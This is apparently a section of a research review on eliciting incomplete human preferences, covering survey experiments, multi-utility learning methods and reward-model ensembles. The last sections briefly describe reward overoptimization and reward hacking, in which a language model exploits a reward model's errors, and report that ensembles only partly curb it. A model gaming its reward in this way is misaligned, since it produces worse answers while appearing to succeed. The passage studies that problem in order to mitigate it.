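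Later work by Keswani and colleagues supports this. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a larger sample, of more than 400 people over three to five sessions, and found that participants changed their answer to the same kidney question between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports twenty interviews in which people explained their kidney decisions aloud. Some changed their minds and some lacked confidence in their answers, partly because they wanted more information about the patients. An engineer who sees only a reversed answer cannot tell whether the person made an error, changed their mind for a reason, needed more information, or found the choice hard.

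Data from individuals can still be useful when their answers are unstable. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also collected answers over two weeks, models of individuals predicted better than models of groups or of stability levels.

McElfresh and colleagues let people abstain but did not repeat the questions, while Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions but forced a choice. The theorems on what comparison data can reveal require both abstention and repetition. Without a study that combines them, we cannot tell whether people abstain from the same kidney questions on different days.

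### Inferring incompleteness from paid choices

Economists usually prefer choices with real money at stake to answers about imaginary patients, but a single paid choice does not distinguish indifference from incompleteness either. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that Leonard Savage discussed this problem in 1954 and settled for the relation "is not preferred to", which covers both.

Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) tried to distinguish indifference from an inability to rank options by letting people postpone a risky choice at a small cost. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, so she should choose now and save the money. Someone who cannot rank the options may pay to keep both open. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. Their design handles indifference well, but a person with a complete ranking might also pay to wait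 if she expected to learn something or liked flexibility.

Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) in effect used a small improvement test. People chose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or left the choice to a random device. The experimenters varied the known odds. A person who has complete preferences and likes better odds can be indifferent at only one value of those odds. Many people chose the random device at several values, which simple indifference cannot explain.

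But a taste for randomising can also explain this behaviour. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour wins with unknown probability, but tossing a coin to choose the colour wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. A person who ranks every option by its worst case strictly prefers the coin toss to either bet. Her preferences are complete, but she would still choose the coin toss if one of the bets were slightly improved.

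Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people endorse such behaviour when they understand it. Their laboratory subjects partly misunderstood the problem, so the choices did not reflect preferences alone. After further explanation, the choices became more consistent with theories in which people dislike unknown odds. Confusion can therefore distort paid choices too, and clearing it up may strengthen the rival explanation of Cettolin and Riedl's result.

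Agranov and Ortoleva gave more direct evidence of deliberate randomising in an experiment published in 2017. They told people that the same question would come up several times in a row, and a large majority still varied their answers at least once. Neither forgetting nor a change of mind over days can explain this. The result shows that varied answers are often intentional, but it does not show why, because a wish to randomise is compatible with indifference, a range of weights, or a complete ranking that puts the mixture first.

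Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people state directly that they could not rank two gambles. The experimenters estimated each person's preferences from these answers and based payments on the estimates, so people had a reason to answer truthfully. About 40 percent of subjects reported some incompleteness, though not often. It was about as common when the odds were known as when they were not, which suggests that uncertain tastes mattered more than uncertain beliefs. Subjects were more inconsistent and reversed their choices more often when they were forced to choose. Indirect signs of incompleteness appeared in up to 98 percent of subjects. The gap between 40 and 98 percent matters to anyone building a detector, because the higher figure counts inconsistencies as incompleteness, and some of them could be ordinary error.

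The experiment in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* used small fines to encourage careful answers. Subjects received some money and then picked one or more options from each of a series of menus. At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random. A subject who had picked every option on it received one at random and kept all her money. A subject who had picked only some of the options could take any of those for free, but had to pay part of her money to switch to one she had rejected.

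These rules discourage people from narrowing a menu carelessly, but the rules alone do not show whether someone who picks two options finds them equally good or cannot rank them. To find out, researchers need to offer her several menus, including one with a slightly improved option, as in Raz's test.

Preferences can also change with the way an experimenter asks for them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which some people chose between two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach, while others did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive. Pollution, the more prominent concern, was expected to count for more in choosing than in matching, and psychologists have found systematic differences between the two methods. According to *Constructive Decision Theory*, Kfir Eliaz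 and Efe Ok argued in 2006 that incomplete preferences are consistent with such reversals. A person with a range of acceptable weights for pollution could use one end of the range when choosing and the other when matching. But the same data would come from a person who has no settled weights and constructs an answer to suit each question.

### The small improvement test on ordinary people

Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, gave Raz's test to about 400 people online. In one version, people judged whether a successful career as a lawyer was better than, worse than, or neither better nor worse than a career as an artist. They then compared the artist's career with the lawyer's career plus two extra holidays, and finally compared the lawyer's career with and without the holidays. Other participants answered the same questions about two law firms, which most people would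 regard as equally good.

| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 97 |
| Answered "neither" at first | 42 | 92 |
| Still answered "neither" after the improvement | 33 | 9 |
| Also said the holidays made the lawyer's career better | 20 | 1 |

The last row contains the people who completed Raz's pattern. Messerli and Reuter say that these people violated transitivity, but they did only if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". An agent with incomplete preferences can give all three answers and still have transitive preferences.

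Among people who began with "neither", 48 percent of those who compared the two careers showed the full pattern, compared with 1 percent of those who compared the firms. In a second version, people compared sport with an evening out, and one fitness club with another, and the improvement was a dollar. Seventeen people showed the full pattern for sport and the evening out, and four showed it for the clubs. The full pattern is therefore fairly good evidence against a tie, at least across a group.

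But the test also misses some people. Thirteen of the 33 who stuck with "neither" then said that the holidays did not improve the lawyer's career. Two holidays may have been too few to matter to some of them, and others may have repeated an answer they had already given twice.

A follow-up gives reason to suspect the second explanation. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, asked 151 people to name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and then offered a 5 percent discount on one. Of the 64 who still answered "neither", 38 said the discounted option was no better than the same option at full price. But when the researchers asked 103 other people only about that comparison, 88 percent said the discount made the option better.

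People who care little about discounts are also more likely to stay with "neither", so the 64 were not a random sample. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone outside the 64 thought the discount an improvement, 25 percent of the first group rejected it, compared with 12 percent of the second. The order of the questions probably made some people deny an improvement they would otherwise have recognised. An experimenter could ask about the improvement first, or put the questions in separate sessions.

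The importance of a choice may also affect the results. Of the people who still answered "neither" after the discount, 17 of 29 completed the pattern for courses of study, but only 6 of 21 for drinks and 3 of 14 for events. In a further experiment with 161 people, the choice was between living in two countries, and the improvement was a dollar a week. The pattern appeared in 13 of 39 people when the stay was for one year and 22 of 42 when it was for 25 years, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.084). These results don't refute Tenenbaum's view that even choices between pastries can fit Raz's pattern, since some people completed it for drinks, and others may have given trivial questions less thought.

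Finding how large an improvement settles a choice is more informative than testing a single small one. Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who could not rank careers in law and architecture how many extra holidays one career would need to offer for them to prefer it. The average answer was about nine days, but answers varied widely. The equivalent question for an ensemble is how much Lisbon must improve before every member prefers it.

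The two philosophers used the same answers to argue that the careers were comparable. They reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could settle the choice, so people who valued holidays more should need fewer of them. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how highly people rated holidays and how many they needed. But a person who compares the careers and weighs holidays against the rest should also need fewer days if she values each day more. The lack of correlation therefore counts against that account as much as against strict incomparability, and it may only mean that the ratings were a poor measure of how much people valued holidays.

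The nine days also weaken their reply to the epistemic view that one career is better but people cannot tell which. They thought it implausible that most people would still fail to detect their preference after an improvement. But if people's uncertainty about their own ranking is worth nine days of holiday, an improvement of two days should leave most of them uncertain.

### Whether people can report the difference

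None of these small improvement studies directly tests Wang's claim that respondents cannot tell incommensurability from indifference. Messerli and Reuter offered "neither better nor worse" as a single answer, which gave respondents no way to distinguish the two. Their results do show that an experimenter can use three answers to partly distinguish them, without asking people to name the difference. People responded to the improvement very differently when the options were two careers than when they were two law firms.

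Chang and others hold that a coin toss is appropriate for equally good options but not in a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli therefore asked 146 people whether flipping a coin would be an appropriate way to decide. In the choices between drinks, events and courses, 65 percent of people for whom the discount settled the choice said yes, compared with 58 percent of those for whom it did not. The samples are small enough that the true difference could be 20 points or more. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. Among people choosing a country, 75 percent accepted a coin toss for a one-year stay and 50 percent for a 25-year stay. Chang's claim is about what people should do, so a survey cannot refute it, but an engineer should not treat a willingness to flip a coin as a sign of either a tie or a hard choice.

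Wang's doubt is therefore well founded for a single answer such as "flip a coin" or "neither", but less so for a sequence of linked questions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* proposes letting people report conflict and indifference separately. Its example of conflict is choosing whether to save your mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley, and its example of indifference is choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Most people could probably tell these cases apart, so a fair test of Wang's claim would offer both answers on less extreme pairs, then slightly improve one option in each pair and ask again, and repeat all the questions some weeks later. If people who reported indifference took the improved option and people who reported conflict did not, the reports would be enough for a machine to distinguish the two.

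Developers who already train on human indecision have to work with coarser records. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on kidney questions. Light fine-tuning made the models agree with people more and express indecision more often, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate. The human data came mainly from Western, educated populations, and people's and models' answers can change with the wording and the response format. If the human answers are coin tosses, a model that reproduced them perfectly would also toss a coin between the patient who has three drinks a week and the patient who has four.

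## Simulations and benchmark tests of methods that learn several utilities

Each model that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to the answers about kidney allocation gave a person one utility function. Other programs learn several utility functions for the same person, often from choices where the person may keep more than one option. Researchers have tested these programs mostly on simulated people whose utilities they wrote, so the tests check whether a program can recover a conflict that the researchers built in.

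### Learning from choices that keep several options

A choice function takes a set of options and returns the ones a person would keep. Suppose a shopper looks at five laptops, rejects three and keeps two. Each rejected laptop is worse than at least one that she kept, though she doesn't have to say which. The two she kept could be equally good or incommensurable. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) assume that exact ties never occur, so they treat the kept options as incommensurable.

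In one model, Alice has several hidden utilities and follows the maximality rule, rejecting a laptop only if another one scores higher on all of them. The hidden utilities are not raw features such as speed and weight. If they were, the program would just list the Pareto optimal laptops. For the fruit buyer who accepts any weight on apples from 0.4 to 0.8, a successful program could learn two utilities, one with a weight of 0.4 on apples and the other with 0.8.

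1. The program fixes a number of utilities, d, and gives each one a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. This assumes that similar options tend to have similar utilities, but it does not assume any particular formula.
2. For two options x and y, the program computes the chance that x beats y on every utility. This chance, P(x, y), is the product of Φ((uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))/σ) over the d utilities, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ controls how often Alice makes mistakes.
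3. For each pair that Alice kept, the likelihood includes the factor 1 − P(x, y) − P(y, x), the chance that neither option beats the other on every utility.
4. For each option v that she rejected, the likelihood includes the chance that at least one kept option beats v on every utility. This is 1 minus the product of 1 − P(o, v) over all the kept options o.
5. The program combines these factors with the Gaussian processes to find which utilities are plausible. It then draws samples of them to predict new choices.

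*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, gives an example of a simulated person with two hidden utilities. When she chooses between options that score (9.10, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), she keeps both because each scores higher on one utility. When she chooses between the second option and one that scores (7.25, 1.79), she keeps only the second option, which scores higher on both utilities.

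When σ is 1, the likelihood gives a 64 percent chance of keeping both options in the first pair. Nearly all the remaining probability is on keeping only (9.10, 8.88), because its deficit of 0.37 on the first utility is small enough for Alice to misjudge. When σ is 0.1, the chance of keeping both rises above 99 percent. For the pair that includes (7.25, 1.79), the chance of keeping only the better option is 88 percent when σ is 1.

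To choose the number of utilities, the program starts with one and adds more until its predictions stop improving. It estimates the probability it would have assigned to each observed choice without having seen that choice, then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues avoid refitting the model for every choice by reweighting samples from a single fit. In a test with 50 choices from sets of three options, generated by two utilities, the totals were −882 for one utility, −34 for two, −42 for three and −50 for four. Higher is better, so the program correctly chose two, as it did in three similar tests.

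### Pareto embeddings and the benchmark scores

*Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) had earlier used a neural network for the same task. The network maps each option to a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and the program keeps the options whose points are Pareto optimal. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. One applies when any option dominates an option that should be kept, or comes within a margin of 1 of doing so. Another applies when no option clearly dominates one that should be rejected. The other two keep similar options close together and all the points near zero.

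Even if the network gave the two options above their true scores, it would incur a penalty of 0.63. The option at (9.10, 8.88) is far ahead on one utility but only 0.37 behind on the other, and that smaller gap is 0.63 short of the required margin. The small gap also increases the Gaussian process method's uncertainty about this pair, but that method represents the uncertainty as a probability.

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the network on 14 benchmark problems from multi-criteria optimisation. For most of them, they generated 40,960 sets of ten options and marked the Pareto-optimal options in each set as the correct choice. They scored the network by averaging the percentage of Pareto-optimal options it kept and the percentage of other options it rejected, so random selection scores 50 percent. The network beat random selection on every problem and exceeded 90 percent on five. It always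 used two dimensions, although some problems had five underlying objectives.

Benavoli and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten of these problems, giving both methods the true number of objectives. The Gaussian process method scored significantly higher. They found that the network often failed to learn utilities that fitted even its training data. An engineer who used such a network to flag hard choices could therefore get false flags from poor fitting alone.

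The researchers also used five datasets of physical measurements, one of which records the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts. They treated three measurements in each dataset as utilities and kept both options in a pair whenever the measurements conflicted. Rival methods always output a single winner, so for those methods the researchers chose the winner of each conflicting pair by majority vote among the three measurements or by a coin toss. The table gives accuracy on new pairs.

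| Dataset | Gaussian process choice method | Best rival, majority vote | Best rival, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 90% | 87% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | 93% | 90% | 80% |

These scores come from slightly different tasks. A method that always names a winner is wrong on every pair where the correct answer is to keep both, so its accuracy is only meaningful when measured against the votes or coin tosses, and coin tosses are unpredictable. The more useful result is that the choice method identified the conflicting pairs well after training on a sample of the pairs. It also chose three utilities for every dataset, although two did almost as well for EDM (−138 against −136).

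### What a test with a known answer leaves open

These experiments show that if people reject options only when their utilities agree, a program can recover the utilities from a moderate amount of data. They can also expose a bad algorithm, as they did with the neural network. But the experimenter decided in advance that keeping both options means conflict, so the tests can't show that real people who keep both options are conflicted.

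Benavoli and colleagues give another reason for keeping two laptops. Alice may not know whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work. They also represent this uncertainty with several utilities, so their program would flag both cases the same way. Benavoli and Azzimonti add that the utilities could belong to different people. If several shoppers shared one account, the program could learn a utility for each and report a conflict that no single shopper feels.

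A person with a single utility can produce data that fit several. Suppose three hotels are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 to someone who notices only differences greater than 1. She prefers the third hotel to the first and cannot rank either against the second. Two utilities reproduce her answers if they score the hotels (0, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 2), because the third beats the first on both utilities and the second conflicts with each of the others. I. Rabinovitch proved in 1978 that three rankings are always enough to reproduce this kind of behaviour over a finite list of options. Finding two or three utilities therefore does not show that the person has conflicting values.

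The poor totals for a single utility don't show it either, because in the Gaussian process method a model with one utility always predicts a single winner, so it fails whenever someone keeps two options for any reason. A fairer comparison would use a model with one utility and a minimum difference in utility that the person can detect.

### One score with a threshold

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties by requiring the winner to be ahead by a margin. If x's score is D higher than y's and the margin is η, x wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(η − D)), y wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(η + D)), and otherwise they tie. When η is about 0.69, two options with equal scores tie with probability one third. If one score is higher by 2, the chance of a tie falls to 15 percent.

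In Roger Davidson's 1970 version, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' strengths. This chance also depends only on the difference between the options' scores, and it is highest when the scores are equal. Liu, Ge and Zhu's *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied models of this kind to language models and found that ignoring ties makes the learned rewards worse.

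Indecision in a tie model means that two options are close, but in a model with several utilities the options can be far apart. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use the term "proper incomparability" only for indecision in models with several utilities. They describe indecision in a tie model as a limited ability to tell the options apart, which produces errors if the person has to choose anyway.

Raz's small improvement test can separate the two, but it needs at least two improvements in a row. As explained in the first section, a fixed margin on a single score can leave a pair unranked after one noticeable improvement, but not after two.

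With two utilities, a pair can stay unranked for longer as one option improves. For example, suppose two options score (9.10, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05). If the second option improves by 1.5 on both utilities three times, it reaches (13.97, 7.55). It still scores lower than the first option on the second utility, so the pair remains unranked. A series like this is therefore evidence of more than poor discernment.

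The result also depends on which option the experimenter improves. If (9.10, 8.88) rises by only 0.4 on both utilities, it beats its rival on both and the choice looks like an ordinary tie, so the experimenter should improve each option in turn. She also can't judge how small an improvement is from the utilities the program has learned. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon explain that, without noise, choices identify each utility only up to an increasing transformation, so a gap of 0.37 could be stretched to any size without changing any choice.

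A threshold that varies from pair to pair is harder to rule out. Ben, the traveller in the section on comparison data, compares prices more precisely than cities, so he could pass a long series of improvements with only a single utility.

### Gaps that close as answers arrive

Robust ordinal regression also keeps many utility functions for one person, but for a different reason. Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński (2008) introduced it in *Ordinal Regression Revisited*. A person compares a few familiar options, and the method keeps every value function that reproduces her answers. Each function adds up one score per criterion, and each score can follow any curve that never falls as the option improves on that criterion.

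One option is necessarily preferred to another if every remaining utility function scores it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does. Linear programming can check both conditions without listing the functions. If neither option is necessarily preferred to the other, the answers so far have not settled the comparison.

For simplicity, suppose the method considers only weighted sums of price and architecture, and a traveller using it has an exact weight of 0.50 on price. Before she answers anything, every weight from 0 to 1 is possible, so the program can rank two cities only if one dominates the other. Barcelona scores 4 on price and 8.5 on architecture. She prefers Lisbon to Barcelona when Lisbon scores 8 on price and 5 on architecture, so her weight must be above 0.467. When Lisbon's architecture score is 4 instead, she prefers Barcelona, so her weight must be below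 0.529.

The program can now rank Barcelona above Lisbon at (8, 2.5), although it never asked her about that pair, because Lisbon scores higher only at weights above 0.6. It still can't rank Barcelona against Lisbon at (8, 4.6), where the two score equally at a weight of about 0.494. She would choose Lisbon, and the program could learn this by asking one more question. It fails to rank some pairs for this traveller only because it lacks information, and each useful answer lets it rank more of them.

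If Ana, who accepts every weight from 0.40 to 0.60, could decline to answer, the program's set of possible weights would shrink towards that range and then stop. She would rank only the pairs that all her weights rank the same way, so her answers would never rule out a weight inside the range. If the program forced her to choose, she might take Lisbon at (8, 4) one day and reject it at (8, 5) the next, and no weight fits both answers. The same algorithm can therefore find hard choices, but only if people may decline to answer and the program keeps asking until the set stops shrinking.

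Ranking with abstention handles uncertainty similarly. In *Predicting Partial Orders*, Weiwei Cheng, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues (2010) train an ensemble of ranking models and record, for each pair of options, the share of models that rank one above the other. The program ranks a pair only if this share reaches a threshold. It raises the threshold until the preferences contain no cycles, then adds the comparisons that follow by transitivity. For the three jurors from the section on the philosophical argument, a threshold of two thirds would produce a cycle through all four options. Any higher threshold would leave only the unanimous preference for A over D.

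Cheng and colleagues measure how many pairs the program ranks and how many of those it ranks correctly. The correct answer ranks every pair, so the program abstains only to avoid mistakes, and a perfect program would never abstain. The scores can therefore show that an ensemble abstains when it is likely to be wrong, but not that it can detect when two options have no ranking.

### Keeping a person's priorities separate

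Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si, in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model conflict and indifference separately. In their model, a person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. When she compares two options, she adds up the weighted advantages of each to get two totals, s⁺ and s⁻, but doesn't subtract one from the other. Two thresholds then determine her state of mind.

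- She is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold τᵣ, because little is at stake either way.
- She is in conflict if enough is at stake but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than τₖ times their sum.
- Otherwise, she prefers the option with the larger total.

For the holiday program, suppose a traveller gives price and architecture a weight of 0.5 each, and divide the scores by ten so that they run from 0 to 1. Lisbon's advantage in price is worth 0.2 and Barcelona's advantage in architecture 0.225. If τᵣ is 0.25 and τₖ is 0.2, she is in conflict, because the sum of the advantages (0.425) is above τᵣ and their difference (0.025) is well below τₖ times the sum (0.085). For the two hotels at (6, 6) and (6.1, 5.9), the sum is only 0.01, so she is indifferent. An ensemble with a plain unanimity rule would flag both choices.

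The conflict rule is equivalent to a unanimity rule. With τₖ at 0.2, a preference requires the larger total to be at least 1.5 times the smaller, which means the option must win however we raise or lower each priority's weight by up to 20 percent. For equal weights on price and architecture, the weight on price then ranges from 0.40 to 0.60, the same range as the five members in the holiday program. Both rules put the traveller in conflict when Lisbon is at (8, 5.8), where the ratio is 1.48, and have her prefer Lisbon at (8, 5.9), where it is 1.54.

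But the rule also describes a person with one exact set of weights who is less precise when the options differ more. Her margin is τₖ times the total at stake, so it is wide for two cities and narrow for two versions of one trip. Flanigan and Si add noise to the answers using Rao and Kupper's formula, but with a margin that varies in this way. So we can't tell by fitting the model to someone's answers whether she has a range of reasonable weights, as Wang's argument requires, or a complete ranking that she can't see clearly.

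The indifference rule has the odd consequence that the traveller is indifferent between a hotel at (6.1, 6) and one at (6, 6), even though the first is better on price and no worse on architecture, because so little is at stake. Some people may behave this way, such as those who chose to flip a coin between a kidney patient who had three drinks a week and one who had four.

### Priorities about the whole rule

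Some priorities concern how a decision rule treats people overall. Suppose a program must give each of two identical goods to Alan or Beth, and a person wants them to have one each. This person's answer to who should get the first good depends on who will get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is perfectly balanced in this way, forced choices about single cases provide no information about it, however many the program collects.

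The resulting error can be large. Suppose this person puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on helping her brother Alan. Her answers will reflect only her wish to help Alan, so the program will give him both goods. By her own weights, that scores 0.1, while giving each recipient one good scores 0.95.

If she is allowed to report indecision, her answer depends on how she imagines the rest of the rule. If she averages over who might get the second good, equality gives her no reason to favour either person, which tends towards indifference. If she thinks of the best case for each answer, equality gives her a strong reason for both, which tends towards conflict. Yet she has no difficulty choosing between complete rules. A flag on a single case may therefore mean only that the question left out something she needed to know, and an engineer can check this by asking her about the complete rules.

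### The cost of forcing a choice

In their simulations, Flanigan and Si used simpler priorities, each valuing one feature of a candidate. Every decision involved five candidates with five random features, and the program had to learn a simulated person's weights by asking her to compare two candidates at a time. At each step, it considered 50 random pairs and asked about the one whose answer it expected to be most informative. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 sets of true weights.

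In one experiment, both thresholds were 0.25 and the person always had to choose. At these thresholds, a person with all her weight on one feature is indifferent between the two candidates in about 44 percent of random pairs. The program used the Bradley-Terry model for the person's answers. But when she was undecided, she actually tossed a coin, went by her most important priority that favoured one candidate, or picked the candidate most like herself.

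These habits caused errors in the learned weights of 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. People who went by their top priority raised its learned weight by 0.13 on average, and people who favoured candidates like themselves shifted the weights towards their own features. The table shows how much worse the program's decisions were, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

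| How the person chooses when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the more similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because the program usually still ranks the candidates in roughly the right order. But Flanigan and Si measure loss by the person's weighted total, and they explicitly do not claim that she most prefers the rule with the highest total. If she is in conflict over two candidates, the measure still counts one of them as the right choice. It therefore measures how well the program recovers her weights, but not how often it would correctly flag a hard choice.

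### Allowing the person to report indecision

In another experiment, the simulated person could report conflict and indifference. Flanigan and Si give some evidence that real people could do something similar. They examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people talked through kidney decisions, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. Eight people showed such signs in at least two of their three decisions.

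The researchers compared two other programs with one that used these reports. The first forced a choice from a person who always followed the Bradley-Terry model, which is the ideal case for forced choices. The second discarded every undecided answer. The table gives the results with both thresholds at 0.4 and with both at 0.6. The largest possible weight error is 2.

| Measure | Uses reports | Ideal forced choice | Discards undecided answers |
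|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error after 100 questions, thresholds 0.4 | 0.014 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average loss after 25 questions, thresholds 0.4 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Average loss after 25 questions, thresholds 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 5.4% |

With thresholds of 0.4, the program that used reports brought its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, few enough for a person to answer in one sitting. The ideal forced-choice program still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. It did better only at the highest thresholds, where the person was undecided about almost everything. Discarding undecided answers works badly because the remaining answers are not a random sample, so the program may never find the right weights.

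An undecided answer is useful because it limits the possible weights. A report of conflict means the advantages on each side nearly balance, and a report of indifference means the candidates differ mostly in features the person cares little about. The program learned almost as fast when it also had to estimate the thresholds.

Giving the person separate answers for conflict and indifference, rather than a single answer for both, made almost no difference. This is consistent with the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues that a single answer cannot separate ties from incomparability, because their model makes no assumption about how answers to different questions are related. Flanigan and Si's program is given every candidate's features and assumes that the same weights apply to every pair. Once it has learned the weights and thresholds, it can calculate which kind of indecision each pair should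 produce. If the assumed model is wrong, these labels will be wrong too.

The size of the advantage also depends on a convenient assumption about noise. In the main model, a simulated person sometimes confuses preference with conflict, but she reports indifference exactly when the amount at stake is below the threshold. Each of her answers therefore gives the program one error-free fact about her weights, while every forced choice is noisy. A simulation with errors at both thresholds would show how much of the gain would remain if her reports were less reliable.

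Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the gains may be smaller if the questions are chosen at random instead of carefully selected, and that real people may overuse an indecision button to save effort. If a tired person pressed it for two very different candidates, the program would infer that her priorities nearly cancelled out and adjust her weights to match.

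## Experiments with ensembles of trained reward models

Researchers can't check a reward model trained on thousands of people's comparisons the way they checked the simulations, because nobody knows the true utilities behind the answers. Most experiments instead test whether the members of an ensemble disagree on the pairs that the ensemble gets wrong. This differs from testing whether they disagree on hard choices, where neither option is wrong.

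### How the members come to differ

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained to predict text. Developers replace its final layer with one that outputs a score, then train it further on human comparisons, which is called fine-tuning. The simplest way to get several ensemble members is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new layer. Developers can also give each member a different sample of the comparisons, or start each from a separately pretrained language model, which takes far more compute. The method that uses the least compute attaches several output layers, called heads, to one shared network.

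Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, used the method that takes the least computation. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze the network, and trained ten heads on top of it. Each head is a list of 2,048 weights, one for each feature the network computes. On all four test sets, the median variance of the ten scores for an answer was above 3. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied from head to head, but this doesn't show that any two heads ranked the answers differently.

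Like the members of the holiday program, these heads each put different weights on the same features, but nobody has named the 2,048 features or decided which weights on them are reasonable. The heads also probably share a single best solution, because their training problem is convex, with no separate local minima, and there are far more comparisons than weights. If so, they would have agreed had training continued to convergence. They disagreed after half a pass through the data largely because they had started with different weights.

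The members of Wang's ensemble differ because reasonable people weigh price and architecture differently, so their disagreement should remain no matter how much data is added. Trained reward models are all trained to predict the same scores from the same kind of evidence, so their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty mixed with the effects of random differences in training.

### What developers do with disagreement

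Some developers lower an answer's reward when an ensemble's members disagree about it. This discourages a language model in training from producing answers whose high scores may be mistakes. Others use active learning, asking people about the comparisons on which the members disagree most and hoping to learn more from each judgment. Few experiments test disagreement as a flag for hard choices.

These uses require different uncertainty scores on a hard choice. Suppose 10,000 people have compared two answers and split evenly because they were all torn. For active learning, the score should be low, since one more person's choice would teach the model almost nothing. A low score would do no harm in setting rewards either, because the model has already learned as much about this pair as forced choices can teach it. Flagging the pair as a hard choice, however, requires a high score, so an uncertainty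 score can be excellent for active learning and still be useless for detecting hard choices.

### Early results

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active learning on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. All the ensemble members started from the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiment, and each trained on a random half of the comparisons. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and asked for the human answer to the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. Choosing the comparison on which the members' predictions varied most did not significantly improve accuracy over choosing at random, and neither did two other strategies.

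The method may have failed because the disagreement was uninformative or because the program used it badly. To find out which, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a reward model trained on all the human data. They knew this model's probability of choosing each summary in a pair, so they could measure exactly how far the ensemble's prediction was from it. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and this error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement included about 25% of the pairs with the top 10% of errors, compared with 10% under random selection.

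The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, even though disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70 percent chance of winning, people chose that summary about 70 percent of the time.

The same experiment shows how predicting errors differs from detecting hard choices. If the stand-in chooses each summary in a pair half the time and every ensemble member predicts this probability, the error is zero, and an ideal uncertainty score would be zero too. Gleave and Irving regard such pairs as a nuisance for active learning because their answers are so random.

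Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from one pretrained model and stayed close to it. Earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues supports this explanation. In 2017, they found that a similar method helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, where the members did not share a pretrained language model. However, Gleave and Irving tested only summaries, and their program could choose only from existing comparisons, which may have led them to underestimate the benefit of active learning.

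*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Thomas Coste and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a program optimizes a reward model's score so far that the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. A larger reward model judged the answers in place of people. One rule scored each answer by the lowest score from any member of the ensemble, and another subtracted a penalty for variance from the average score. When the program generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, both rules almost eliminated the problem and improved performance by up to 70 percent. Like Γ-maximin, however, they use disagreement to rank answers but don't report it.

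### Errors that members share

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles worked better, as one would expect from Gleave and Irving's explanation. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors, because all the members of an ensemble made some of the same errors.

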